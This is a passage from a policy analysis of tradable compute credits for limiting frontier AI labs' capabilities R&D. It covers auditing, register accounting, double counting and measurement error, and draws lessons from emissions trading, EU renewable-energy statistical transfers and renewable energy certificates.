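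The group also considers keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much a lab would gain by building the results into its frontier models. A credit scheme could use these estimates to set the charge for safety research. The August model assumed that a 25% safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of R&D would. On that assumption, the register could charge an hour of safety research at a fifth of the rate for capabilities work, though the true figure would vary from project to project.

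A lab may decide to train on customer data after it has classified the compute used to serve those customers. For example, it might use a million GPU-hours to answer questions in March, count them as serving customers, and decide in October to train on the conversations. Larsen and Dean would reclassify those hours as capabilities, even if the lab paraphrased the conversations first. But if the lab had sold credits in June based on the original figure, some of them would not be backed by a surplus. The register would have to charge the lab's account when the lab used the data. The August post proposes a ban on training with customer data, which would avoid this correction, but labs would lose a source of data that they may value highly.

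Training can include inference, which is confusing because the word suggests serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, the lab scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The attempts are inference, and the chips do much the same work as when the model answers a customer. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for its next model, o3, and that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4.

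A regulator can't classify work by the type of computation. If a project uses 10 million hours to adjust the model and another 10 million to generate attempts, a rule that covered only "training" might record half of the total. Larsen and Dean classify the attempts as internal inference and count them as capabilities work when they help make a model more capable. An auditor therefore has to trace where the output went, so the logs must include links between jobs.

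### Accounting principles

Financial accountants have long had to deal with costs that fit two headings and figures that nobody can know exactly. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, borrow from their methods. The paper is about laws that apply once a model's development passes a threshold of cost or compute, but most of its seven principles carry over to credits:

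1. Count everything a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, abandoned versions and the training of any model that teaches the final one.
2. Leave out the cost and compute behind free, openly available resources that other people made.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
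5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The first principle responds to cases like DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, the model that V3 learned from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends letting developers leave out discarded branches of work. Casper and colleagues think this would create loopholes. The case against the Forum's approach is even clearer for a cap on all capabilities R&D, because failed experiments use chip time and the lab learns from them. A lab that logs every job doesn't have to decide which model each job belongs to.

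Casper and colleagues' exemption for risk reduction is narrow in the same way as Larsen and Dean's. Filtering child abuse material out of training data would qualify. Developers would have to justify each exemption in the report, because Casper and colleagues expect some developers to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work.

Estimates are unavoidable when a lab buys part of its research from other firms. A company that sends queries to another firm's model often won't know how much compute they took, but it knows what it paid. If it spent $6 million and chips rented for $3 an hour, the regulator could record 2 million GPU-hours as an upper estimate. The true number is probably lower, because the price also covers the seller's other costs and profit. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish approved methods and tolerable margins of error for such cases. Their sixth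 principle also helps, because regulators can find errors by checking records of cost and compute against each other.

Regular updates to the ratios would cause problems in a market where companies can save credits. Suppose a lab earns 2.5 credits by moving one GB300-hour out of R&D, and the regulator raises the ratio from 2.5 to 8 before the lab uses them. The saved credits would then cover less than a third of an hour of R&D on the same chip. The regulator could fix ratios for a year at a time and announce changes well ahead, or convert old balances when it changes the table, but it would still have to decide who bears the loss.

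### Auditors and places to file

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the lab used the visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Even a perfect classification of 90 million hours of compute is of little use if the lab has another 30 million hours elsewhere. Credits depend on both checks because a lab that shows a surplus on its visible chips may have none once research on hidden chips is counted.

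Auditors can't examine every job equally closely. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those are capabilities research. That would quickly cover a large share of the compute used, but labs also run many small research experiments, for which random sampling is more suitable.

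Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its compute allocation figures are one of three measurements that it began publishing in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to have independent evaluators work inside it and monitor the measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This is a real start, but the figures are a snapshot of one company under its own definitions. The Institute for Progress still lists a fully verifiable data centre among the things that somebody needs to build, and recommends government research programmes on verification.

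Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than verification, since auditors could report privately to a regulator. A credit market would strengthen the case for disclosure, because buyers and rival labs would want to know what a seller's credits were based on.

Where a lab files its report affects how carefully the lab prepares it. Larsen and Dean would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large frontier developers, then move the disclosure as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reporting or a dedicated regulation. They acknowledge that executives could still deceive the auditors and staff could mislead the executives. But they expect that a chief executive and board who were answerable for the figures would order a good deal of checking themselves.

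Financial reports already give some information about how companies use compute. According to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, at most 27% to serving paying customers, and the rest to free access to Claude. The 66% is not comparable to the identical capabilities total in Larsen and Dean's example, because it includes safety research and is a share of spending rather than of compute. The two shares can differ because Anthropic pays more per unit for compute that it rents at short notice. A regulator could use such a filing to check whether a compute disclosure was plausible, but could hardly issue credits from it.

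### What a 6% error does to a credit

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure could withstand a lab with a strong reason to mislead, but they argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even in that case. Nobody has tested this at a frontier lab, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

For pacing alone, an error equal to 6% of a lab's compute might be acceptable. If a lab reported that it had cut capabilities R&D from 66% of its compute to 15%, and the true figure was 21%, most of the reduction would still be real. Trading requires more accuracy because the lab sells the small difference between two large numbers, and the same error could be a large share of that difference.

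Suppose two labs have 100 units of compute each, with a cap of 15 on capabilities R&D. The first reports using 11 units and sells 4 credits to the second, which then uses 19. If the first lab's report was 6 units too low, it actually used 17 and should have bought 2 credits instead of selling 4. Together, the labs have used 36 units against a joint cap of 30. Without trading, the second lab would have stopped at 15, and the same error would have put them only 2 units over.

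This calculation treats the 6% error as a share of all the lab's compute. If the error were instead 6% of the reported R&D figure, it would be about 0.7 units, and 3.3 of the lab's 4 credits would be genuine. Any rule on measurement error in a credit scheme would have to specify which total the percentage applies to.

Some of the error would cancel out over time. If each two-week report could be 6% too high or too low at random, the typical error in the total over 26 reports would be about 1.2%, because the percentage error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent reports. Classification errors don't cancel in this way. A lab that wrongly counts a research programme as safety work in January will probably do the same in every report until December, so the whole error will remain in the annual total.

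A percentage discount on credits is the obvious precaution, but it doesn't suit the problem. If each credit were worth only 0.8 units, the buyer in the example could use 3.2 extra units instead of 4, and there would still be nothing behind them. The error depends on the size of the lab and not on how many credits it sells. Deducting the margin from the surplus works better. With T for the target, U for measured use and e for the margin of error, a lab could sell:

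credits = T − U − e, or zero if that is negative

With a margin of 6, the lab that reported 11 units could sell nothing, while a lab that reported 5 could sell 4 of its 10 surplus units. Buyers could trust the credits as much as they trusted the 6% figure, but a lab would have to cut its R&D from 15 units to below 9 before it could sell any credits, and many honest labs with smaller surpluses would have no reason to cut further. Better audits would therefore increase the supply of credits. If the margin fell from 6 units to 2, the lab that reported 11 could sell 2.

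The regulator could also hold the doubtful part in reserve. The lab that reported 5 units could sell 4 credits at once, and the regulator would hold the other 6 until auditors had finished a closer check. If they found that the lab had used 8 units, the regulator would release 3 of the 6 credits and cancel the rest. Honest labs would eventually get their full surplus, though they would have to wait for some of the money. They would also have a reason to keep good records, because good records would help the auditors finish sooner and release the remaining credits for sale.

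## How a transfer on paper works, and when it changes nothing

Once an auditor has established how two companies used their compute, the companies can trade credits by changing a few entries in a register. An accounting-only transfer moves credits between accounts without changing any chip, workload or use of compute. The test is whether a list of what every chip does before the sale matches a list made after it.

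Suppose two firms, A and B, each have 100 units of compute a year. (A unit could be a million GPU-hours.) The law requires each firm to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference. A uses 90 units for this and B uses 50. They use the rest, 10 units for A and 50 for B, for other purposes, mainly capabilities R&D, which makes 60 units in total.

Without trade, B has to move 20 units from other uses to serving customers. A is already above the floor and has no reason to change, so other uses fall from 60 units to 40. With trade, A sells B 20 credits. Both firms then comply without moving any compute, and other uses stay at 60. The scheme's only effect is that B pays A for the credits.

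### The entries in the register

The register starts from the auditor's measured balance, 90 units of inference for A and 50 for B. A is 20 units above its floor, so the register issues it 20 credits, each with a serial number that identifies the firm and the year. At the same time, it subtracts 20 from the inference it counts for A. A sells the credits to B, and the register enters them in B's account. They count toward B's compliance only when B hands them in. The register then retires them and adds 20 to the inference it counts for B.

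| Step | Counted for A | Counted for B | Credits not yet retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Issue and correction | 70 | 50 | 20, held by A |
| Sale | 70 | 50 | 20, held by B |
| Retirement | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 140, which is the amount of inference the two firms really did. At the end of the year, the regulator compares each firm's floor with a single sum:

counted inference = measured inference − credits issued + credits retired

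That gives 90 − 20 + 0 = 70 for A and 50 − 0 + 20 = 70 for B. If A can't find a buyer, it can retire its own credits and go back to 90.

Markets with a cap use a similar rule. In *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, the economist Tietenberg explains that the regulator compares a firm's actual use with its cap, adjusted for permits bought or sold. The model in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) includes the same condition as x + y ≤ F, where x is the computing a company does, y is the computing it sells the right to do, and F is the computing its allowances cover. A floor reverses the signs because the firm has to reach the number instead of staying within it.

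The scheme also needs a rule for mistakes. In the American market for sulphur emissions from power stations, an audit at the end of each year compares emissions with allowances. A utility that has emitted too much pays a penalty for every excess ton and forfeits the same number of allowances the following year. Suppose a late audit found that A had given customers only 85 units. Its counted inference would drop to 65, five below the floor. The regulator could fine A, make it buy five credits, and leave B's credits valid. Or it could cancel five of the credits B had used, which would make buyers check their sellers but could put B in breach for a year that had already ended.

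The test for an accounting-only transfer is whether either firm used its compute differently because it expected to trade. The timing of these steps complicates that test. If the register issues credits only after the year's audit, every sale comes too late to change how either firm used its chips that year, and so looks like pure accounting. But B has to decide during the year whether to move its 20 units, and it would probably sign a contract with A in advance. In the example, A did not use its compute differently because of the trade. B would have moved 20 units under a floor without trade, but with trade it did what it would have done with no law at all.

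### Counting the same unit twice

Double counting happens when the same unit of compute is counted towards more than one firm's target, or more than once towards the same firm's. Suppose the register adds 20 to B's account but fails to take 20 off A's. The books now show 160 units of inference when only 140 exist. A still appears to be 20 units above its floor, so it can sell another 20 credits to a third firm, C, which also has 100 units and gives 50 to customers. All three firms then comply on paper, but together they have given only 190 of their 300 units to external inference, or 63%, when the law requires 70%. With correct books, A would have nothing left to sell, and C would have to move 20 of its own units to external inference.

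The register has to retire used credits for the same reason. If B could keep its 20 credits after using them, it could hand them in again next year, even if A had since moved its chips to research.

Selling the same surplus twice is harder to prevent when there are separate registers. If a federal register and a Californian one both issued credits for A's surplus, A could sell 20 credits in each, and each register's books would still balance. To prevent this, the registers would need to share their records of issued credits, or one would have to accept the other's credits and issue none of its own.

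Firms can also double count in their publicity. After the sale, A can truthfully say that 90% of its compute serves customers. But if it also boasts of beating the legal minimum by 20 points, it is claiming units that B has bought to meet that minimum.

### Renting chips and swapping work

Unlike a credit sale, a rental gives the customer the use of chips. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes data-centre operators that rent out access to their chips for fixed periods, often several years. Governments care about who gets this access. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access provides roughly a fifth of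 China's compute.

B could also meet the floor by renting chips from A, if the regulator counted them as B's. B would have to rent 67 units and use them all to serve customers, bringing its inference to 117 units out of 167, or 70%. It would need that many because rented chips add to its total compute as well as its inference. A would be left with 33 units, 23 of them serving customers, which is also 70%. About three quarters of A's customer work would have moved to B, and the two firms together would still be putting 60 units into other uses.

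Swapping work would have the same result. B could run 20 units of A's customer traffic on its chips while A ran 20 units of B's research. If the regulator classified work by whose chips it ran on, both firms would be at 70, but they would still do as much research in total. So moving real chips or work isn't evidence that a scheme has reduced anything. The credit sale leaves the total the same as the swap does, and it costs much less because it doesn't require the engineering to move the work.

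### What trade preserves

The result under the 70% floor follows from four premises.

1. Every credit takes one unit off the seller's count and adds one to the buyer's. Once firms have retired their credits, the total in the books equals the total that auditors measured.
2. If every firm complies, the total is at least the sum of their floors.
3. Trade doesn't determine which firm does the work. B can stay at 50 for as long as another firm is far enough above its own floor.
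4. The floors add up to 140 units, and the two firms were already doing 140 before the law.

The firms can therefore comply without changing anything. More generally, trade keeps the scheme's total the same but can change how much each firm has to do. A paper transfer is harmless only if whoever set the total accounted for the sellers' surplus credits.

The effect of trade on any floor comes from the firms' starting positions. Call the amount by which a firm misses its floor its shortfall, and the amount by which it beats the floor its surplus. The number of units that firms have to move is:

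without trade: sum of shortfalls

with trade: sum of shortfalls − sum of surpluses, or zero if that is negative

With a floor of 70%, B is 20 credits short and A has 20 to spare, so trade reduces the required movement from 20 units to none. With a floor of 65%, A would have 25 credits to sell and B would need only 15. Credits would then be almost worthless, since A would have ten left over whatever price it charged.

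But without trade, the floor brings other uses down to 40 only while A chooses to stay at 90. A can move 20 units to research at any time, which would bring other uses back to 60. Once A has sold its 20 credits, it has to stay at 90 for that year or buy credits back. Both versions of the law therefore allow 60 units of other uses, and the version without trade does better only because A doesn't move its 20 units to research.

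### A higher floor at a lower cost

If the joint floor rises to 80% and the firms can still trade, they need 160 units of inference in total. They have 140, so they have to move 20 units from research to inference. Suppose each unit moved costs A $1 million and B $3 million, because B values its research more. A moves first because its cost is lower, but it has only 10 units left to move, which costs $10 million. B moves the other 10 for $30 million, bringing the total to $40 million.

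| Rule | A's inference | B's inference | Other uses, both firms | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 90 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 70%, no trade | 90 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 70%, with trade | 90 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 80%, no trade | 90 | 80 | 30 | 90 |
| 80%, with trade | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The case for trading is that an 80% floor with trade reduces other uses to 40, as the 70% floor does without trade, but costs the firms 40 instead of 60. The regulator could also use the saving to set a stricter limit. If the firms were willing to bear a cost of 60, an 83% floor with trade would reduce other uses to 33.

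A again sells 20 credits under the 80% floor, and the register entries look the same as before. But only ten of the credits represent inference that A was doing anyway. A earned the other ten by moving chips from research to customer work so that it could sell the credits.

The two firms save money between them, but B may not save any itself. If credits cost 2 each, B spends 30 on moving units and 40 on credits. That total of 70 is less than the 90 it would spend under an 80% floor without trade, but more than the 60 it would spend under a 70% floor without trade. A makes a profit of 30. B would prefer the 80% floor with trade to the 70% floor without it only if credits cost less than 1.5, so it might well lobby against the plan even though the industry as a whole would save money.

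### Dales, Montgomery and the cheapest way to a total

John Dales, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed a market of this kind in 1968 to control water pollution. Most economists writing about pollution then wanted to tax it, while officials preferred to set a legal limit for each polluter. Under Dales's plan, which Tietenberg quotes in *Editor's Introduction*, a government decides that firms may discharge no more than x tons of waste a year into a region's waters for the next five years. It sells x rights, and every firm must hold one for each ton it discharges. Firms with spare rights sell them to firms that need more. Clean-water groups can also buy rights and leave them unused. One attraction for Dales was that "no person, or agency, has to set the price".

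Dales also pointed out that ordinary pollution limits already create valuable rights that their holders can't sell. A has a right of this kind under a floor without trade, because it is free to cut its inference from 90 to 70. Trade lets A sell that freedom to B.

In Dales's example, x is below the amount that firms already discharge. This scarcity gives the rights a price high enough to cut discharges by 10%. The 70% floor creates no such scarcity, since it requires 140 units of inference and the firms already do 140. *Efficiency Without Optimality* (Berta, 2020) recounts that Dales thought politicians, not the market, had to choose x, because nobody could measure all the damage from pollution in dollars. Economists could then help politicians reach that total cheaply.

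Dales offered no formal proof that trade would find the lowest cost. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, supplied one. The main idea carries over to compute. Let m be the number of units each firm moves, C the cost of moving them, and M the total that has to move. The problem is to minimise:

C_A(m_A) + C_B(m_B), where m_A + m_B = M

If the next unit would cost A 1 and B's last unit cost 3, the firms could save 2 by having A move one more and B one fewer. Savings like this run out only when one more unit would cost both firms the same amount, λ:

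C_A′(m_A) = C_B′(m_B) = λ

A market leads to the same point. A firm short of credits moves another unit if that costs less than a credit, and otherwise buys a credit. A firm with a surplus moves another unit if it can sell the credit for more than the move costs. Each firm therefore stops when moving its next unit would cost as much as a credit, and since both face the same price, their marginal costs are equal. In the A and B example, though, A runs out of units before its marginal cost reaches B's, so A moves everything it has and B moves the rest.

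A regulator that knew both firms' costs could get the same result without trade, by setting a floor of 100% for A and 60% for B. But it would have to ask the firms what moving a unit costs them, and each would have a reason to exaggerate. With trade, the regulator doesn't need to know these costs, because the firms have their own reason to find the cheapest split. Tietenberg (2003) explains that both sides gain from a sale, since the seller gets more for the permit than it would gain by using it, and the buyer pays less than the permit is worth to it.

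The regulator's split of the total between the firms affects who pays but, under certain conditions, not how much each firm moves. Hahn and Stavins (2010) call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. If the regulator gave A a floor of 60% and B 100%, the sum would still be 160 units. A would still move ten and B ten, at a cost of 40, but B would have to buy 40 credits instead of 20. If the floors were 100% for A and 60% for B, neither firm would buy any. A government can therefore use the split to win a firm's support without changing how much research the scheme allows.

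Two firms don't make a competitive market, however. Montgomery began his paper with an earlier theoretical scheme in which every market had one buyer and one seller, so nothing forced the price to a competitive level. The same is true of A and B, so A might hold out for almost 3 per credit. If the talks failed, B would have to move 30 units itself. The simple version of the argument also assumes that a unit of research is equally harmful whichever firm does it, which is doubtful if B is the leading lab.

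### Whether paper transfers are a sham

A critic could fairly say that, under the 70% floor with trade, B has paid to have the register show something B didn't do. B's researchers have all the chips they had before, and the public gets only a certificate of compliance. This happens because the total required under the 70% floor is too low to force any change, not because B can buy credits. B also buys 20 credits under the 80% floor, and there other uses fall by a third.

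Defenders of trading can reply that the payment rewards A for serving customers and makes research more expensive for B. This reply is weaker when the total is loose, because the payment then rewards A for its existing mix of work without giving it a reason to move more chips to inference. Suppose A moved its last ten units to inference under the 70% floor, at a cost of 10. It would then have 30 credits, while B would still need only 20, so the price would probably collapse and A would earn less from its sales after spending 10. The payment could still discourage A from moving chips to research if it had been considering that, since it would lose the income from its credits.

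Regulators can also tighten the target later. If the floor rises from 70% this year to 80% next year, the same register and two firms will produce a real reduction. AI Futures Project gives a reason to think a loose first year might do little harm. It argues that slowing down matters most late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety work, whereas a constant limit causes most of its delay earlier. It also recommends piloting its proposed limits early, so working versions are ready at short notice. A year of paper transfers could serve as such a pilot, giving auditors and the keeper of the register practice with real accounts. The danger is that the regulator never raises the floor. Firm A would have some reason to support a higher floor, because scarce credits sell for more, but Firm B would have a reason to fight it.

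The best historical support for trading comes from the American sulphur market. Bills to cut acid rain failed for two decades, and Tietenberg credits trading with lowering the cost enough for one to pass. The bill's target was a cut of 10 million tons from the 1980 level of emissions. Earlier American schemes gave firms credits for going beyond existing pollution rules. Regulation's *The Market for Bads* (1987) found that these schemes had saved firms a lot of money, though far less than they could have, and had almost no effect on the environment. This is what one would expect when a government adds trading but leaves the limits unchanged. Such a scheme succeeds if the aim is to meet existing limits more cheaply, but to pace AI, a government would have to use the saving to set a stricter total.

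One of the early American schemes did make each transfer reduce pollution. From 1976, a new factory in an area that failed its air-quality standard had to buy credits for 120% of the pollution it would add, and the extra 20% were permanently retired. Under a similar rule for compute, B would need 1.2 credits for every unit it was short. A's 20 credits would then cover 16.7 units of B's shortfall, and B would have to move the other 3.3 units itself. Other uses would fall from 60 to 56.7 with the floor still at 70%.

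## Paper transfers in renewable energy and car regulation

European governments have sold each other renewable energy on paper since 2017. Companies have done much the same with certificates for longer, and car makers meet emissions limits by counting cars that their rivals sold. These sales don't change any existing power station or car, just as the sale between firms A and B didn't change their chips. But these markets have run long enough to check whether the payments later changed what anyone built.

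### Renewable energy sold between governments

EU countries have targets for the share of their energy that comes from renewable sources. A country that expects to miss its target can buy part of another country's surplus through a statistical transfer, under Article 8 of Directive 2018/2001 or, for the 2020 targets, Article 6 of an earlier directive. The transfer is recorded in the same way as a trade in a compute register. According to the European Commission, the agreed amount is subtracted from the seller's share and added to the buyer's.

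Take an imaginary country that uses 40,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and gets 3,700 from renewables, or 9.25%. If it buys 700 GWh, its counted share rises to 11%.

Luxembourg was the first buyer. Renewables supplied 5% of its energy in 2015, against a target of 11% for 2020, according to the European Commission's *Agreement on statistical transfers of renewable energy amounts between Lithuania and Luxembourg* (2017). On 26 October 2017 it agreed to buy at least 700 GWh from Lithuania for €10.5 million, or €15 per megawatt-hour (MWh), with an option to go up to 5,500 GWh at the same price. The agreement's text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. A similar deal with Estonia followed in November. For that deal, the European Commission's *Completed transfers*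 lists 300 GWh for 2018 and 400 GWh for 2020, with options for 600 GWh more in each year from 2018 to 2020.

Luxembourg had planned since 2010 to get 2 of the 11 percentage points in its 2020 target from other countries. Both sellers had already passed their own 2020 targets when they signed, so neither had to generate anything extra. In *Lithuania and Luxemburg break new ground with cooperation on renewable energy* (2017), the industry association WindEurope called the Lithuanian deal an "administrative exercise" because it would raise Luxembourg's renewable energy on paper without adding any in Lithuania.

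If Luxembourg had closed the gap at home while the Baltic countries kept their surpluses, Europe would have had up to 1,400 GWh more renewable energy over the period. The Luxembourg government's defence is that the country is small and has little room to generate its own, according to Paperjam's *Renewable surge leaves Luxembourg trailing EU leaders*. That is a reasonable argument for letting it pay for new wind farms elsewhere, but a weaker one for letting it pay for existing ones, so it matters what the sellers did with the money.

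### What the sellers did with the money

Lithuania had to spend the €10.5 million on new energy projects or on renewable energy research. "New" was defined generously enough to include projects already in preparation when the countries signed, and apparently even those under construction if they were less than half finished. Energy efficiency projects counted too. Lithuania had to report its spending every year, but could carry unspent money forward without limit. If Lithuania seriously broke the spending rule, Luxembourg could only end the agreement for future years, and the transfers already made would stand. Lithuania later sold energy to the Brussels region at the same price, and the *Agreement between the Republic of Lithuania and the Brussels-Capital Region* has the same definition of "new" and the same weak remedy.

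The money does seem to have gone to energy. Lithuania transferred 550 GWh in the first stage, worth €8.25 million at the agreed price, and L24 reported the planned use under the headline *Lithuania to invest EUR 8 mln in small scale green energy*.

But €15 per MWh pays for little new capacity. If a megawatt of onshore wind costs €1.5 million and generates 3 GWh a year, the full €10.5 million would pay for 7 megawatts, generating 21 GWh a year. Generating the 700 GWh that Luxembourg had counted would take 33 years, longer than most turbines last. The payment could have added more capacity per euro if Lithuania used it to top up private investment, but it added none if Lithuania would have funded the same projects anyway.

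In the largest transfer, the Netherlands agreed in 2020 to take 8,000 GWh from Denmark, with an option to double the amount. The agreement, published by the Dutch government, set a more specific condition, that Denmark use the payments for a tender for plants that make hydrogen from renewable electricity, with a capacity of perhaps 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency's *Energy agreement between Netherlands* (2022) put the Dutch investment at 1 billion Danish kroner.

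Denmark held the tender, and in October 2023 the Danish Energy Agency chose six projects totalling more than 280 megawatts, well above the original aim. A month later it dropped a 100-megawatt bid by Plug Power, an American manufacturer, because the company couldn't provide a bank guarantee, according to Offshore Energy's *Danish Energy Agency makes new decision on PtX tender winners* (2023). One of the remaining winners was a 9-megawatt project by the developer European Energy at Måde, in Esbjerg. In June 2026, Plug Power (2026) announced that it had installed and commissioned equipment at European Energy's hydrogen plant there. If this is the plant from the winning bid, the Dutch payment helped to build a hydrogen plant, whose equipment was commissioned six years after the deal.

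Most of the money has not been paid out yet. IEA's *Power-to-X (PtX) Tender Pool* (2024) lists grants of about 132 million kroner a year from 2026 to 2034. Hydrogen plants also use renewable electricity rather than generate it, so they can't replace the energy that the Netherlands counted. The tender is still the clearest case of a paper transfer changing what a seller funded. The spending condition caused that change, since the transfer would have been just as valid if Denmark had used the money to cut taxes.

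The Commission's list of ten completed transfers gives spending conditions for only three of them, but it omits the condition in the Brussels agreement. Still, a seller that has already met its target can sell its surplus without promising to build anything.

### Buyers that come back

In January 2026, Luxembourg signed a second deal to buy transfers from Denmark, which covers 2025 to 2030 and follows one for 2021 to 2025. The Luxembourg government's *Exposé des motifs*, a memorandum to the bill that would fund the deal, gives a minimum of 3,500 GWh for €50.6 million and a maximum of 11,300 GWh for €165.4 million. The price is €13.80 per MWh for 2025 and €14.80 after that, slightly below what Luxembourg paid in 2017.

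| Year | Minimum purchase | Binding target for Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,200 GWh | 22% |
| 2026 | None | None |
| 2027 | 1,000 GWh | 28% |
| 2028 | None | None |
| 2029 | None | None |
| 2030 | 1,300 GWh | 37% |

Luxembourg has committed to buying only in years when it has a binding target. (Paperjam gives a smaller commitment for 2025, at least 400 GWh, perhaps because two agreements cover that year.) Slovenia also buys repeatedly. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *Slovenia again uses shortcut to meet national renewables target* (2026), it has reached its 25% target without a transfer only once since 2020. It missed the target by less than half a percentage point in 2024, and its purchase from Croatia for that year was its fourth in five years.

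Countries that buy repeatedly may still be trying to meet their targets themselves. Luxembourg's target more than triples between 2020 and 2030, so it might need to buy from others even if it built quickly. But at around €15 per MWh, another country's surplus is a cheap way to cover any gap, which gives a government little reason to build faster.

Luxembourg also contributes to an EU fund that pays for new plants in other countries, such as solar farms in Finland and wind farms in Estonia. Contributors count part of the plants' output as their own for 15 years. At the time of the memorandum, Luxembourg was the only contributor. The fund ties payments to new plants from the start, while the transfer agreements are meant to create that link afterwards through promises about spending.

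A compute regulator could copy either arrangement. It could let labs sell credits only if they spent the income on, say, safety research. It would then need a stricter definition of new work than Lithuania's and a better remedy than cancelling future sales. An escrow account would help, because the seller would get the money only after an auditor had confirmed the spending. Alternatively, a buyer could pay a lab to move a named cluster from research to customer work, and receive credits for as long as the cluster stayed there.

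The timing of Luxembourg's purchases is also relevant to compute regulation. If a regulator checked labs only in 2027 and 2030, the labs could do as much capabilities R&D as they liked in between. A lab can move its chips back to research the day after a check, whereas renewable plants keep running after the year in which a government checks them.

### Certificates that separate the claim from the electricity

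Once a wind farm feeds power into the grid, nobody can trace it to a particular customer. Registries therefore issue a certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, called a renewable energy certificate (REC) in the US and a guarantee of origin in the EU. The wind farm can sell the electricity to one buyer and the certificate to another. Only the company that retires the certificate can claim to have used the renewable power.

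These claims matter most in corporate emissions reports. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that most large companies use, classifies emissions from purchased energy as scope 2. Companies that follow it calculate these emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emissions rate of its local grid. The market-based method accounts for certificates and supply contracts.

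Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 60,000 certificates at $2 each, its market-based emissions fall to 16,000 tonnes. (This ignores a correction for renewable power that other customers have already claimed.) For $120,000, the company can report a 60% cut without changing how much electricity it uses or where the electricity comes from.

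In a 2022 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues measured how much renewable energy certificates affect the emissions cuts that companies report. According to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*, they examined 115 companies whose climate goals had approval from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate goals against the Paris Agreement. Together, the companies reported cutting their scope 2 emissions by about 31% from 2015 to 2019, but the cut was only about 10% when the researchers removed the effect of certificates.

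The 10% may also include reductions the companies didn't cause, because location-based emissions fall when a grid gets cleaner for any reason, including a government closing coal plants. The companies' own efforts may have cut emissions by less than 10%, or by more if some certificates did lead to new renewable plants.

If companies continued to rely on certificates, 42% of the scope 2 cuts they had promised would not reduce real emissions, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. That projection also depends on certificates adding no renewable power.

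### Whether certificates pay for new plants

Defenders of certificates answer that the money goes to renewable plants. More demand should raise the price of certificates and make more plants worth building. This argument is sound in principle, but the size of the effect depends on the price. A wind farm that generates 300,000 MWh a year and sells its electricity at $35 per MWh earns $10.5 million. Certificates at $2 add $600,000, or less than 6%, and the price may be lower next year. A bank deciding whether to fund the wind farm would probably give that income little weight. At $20, certificates would add $6 million a year and could well decide whether the wind farm is built.

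Prices are low partly because old plants can earn certificates too. A hydroelectric dam that has run for 50 years will keep running whether or not anyone buys its certificates. University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) cites research suggesting that certificate purchases are unlikely to increase renewable production.

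The defence is much stronger for long-term contracts. In a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output for perhaps 10 or 15 years, often before construction starts, and the developer can borrow from a bank against that contract. The plant's certificates may look identical to those from the old dam, but the contract behind them helped get the plant built.

Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the emissions of 206 companies under restrictions on which certificates they could count. The restrictions covered how far away a plant could be, how old it could be, and whether the company had bought its power through a power purchase agreement. Up to half the companies would have fallen behind on their targets. This shows how much companies rely on the looser rules, but not how they would respond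 to stricter ones. Some would presumably sign contracts with new plants.

### Matching the hour and the grid

In October 2025, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol opened a public consultation on a draft revision of its scope 2 rules. The draft would require companies using the market-based method to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The certificates would also have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver power to the company's grid, which is called deliverability. The organisation planned to publish the final standard in 2027, so the older rules still apply.

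Under those rules, a company can match certificates to its electricity use over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 10 MWh every hour, or 240 MWh a day, and buys 240 certificates a day from a solar farm that generates 20 MWh an hour for 12 hours and nothing at night. Annual matching counts all of the data centre's electricity as renewable, but hourly matching counts only the 10 MWh it uses in each hour of daylight, or 120 MWh a day, so its renewable share is 50%.

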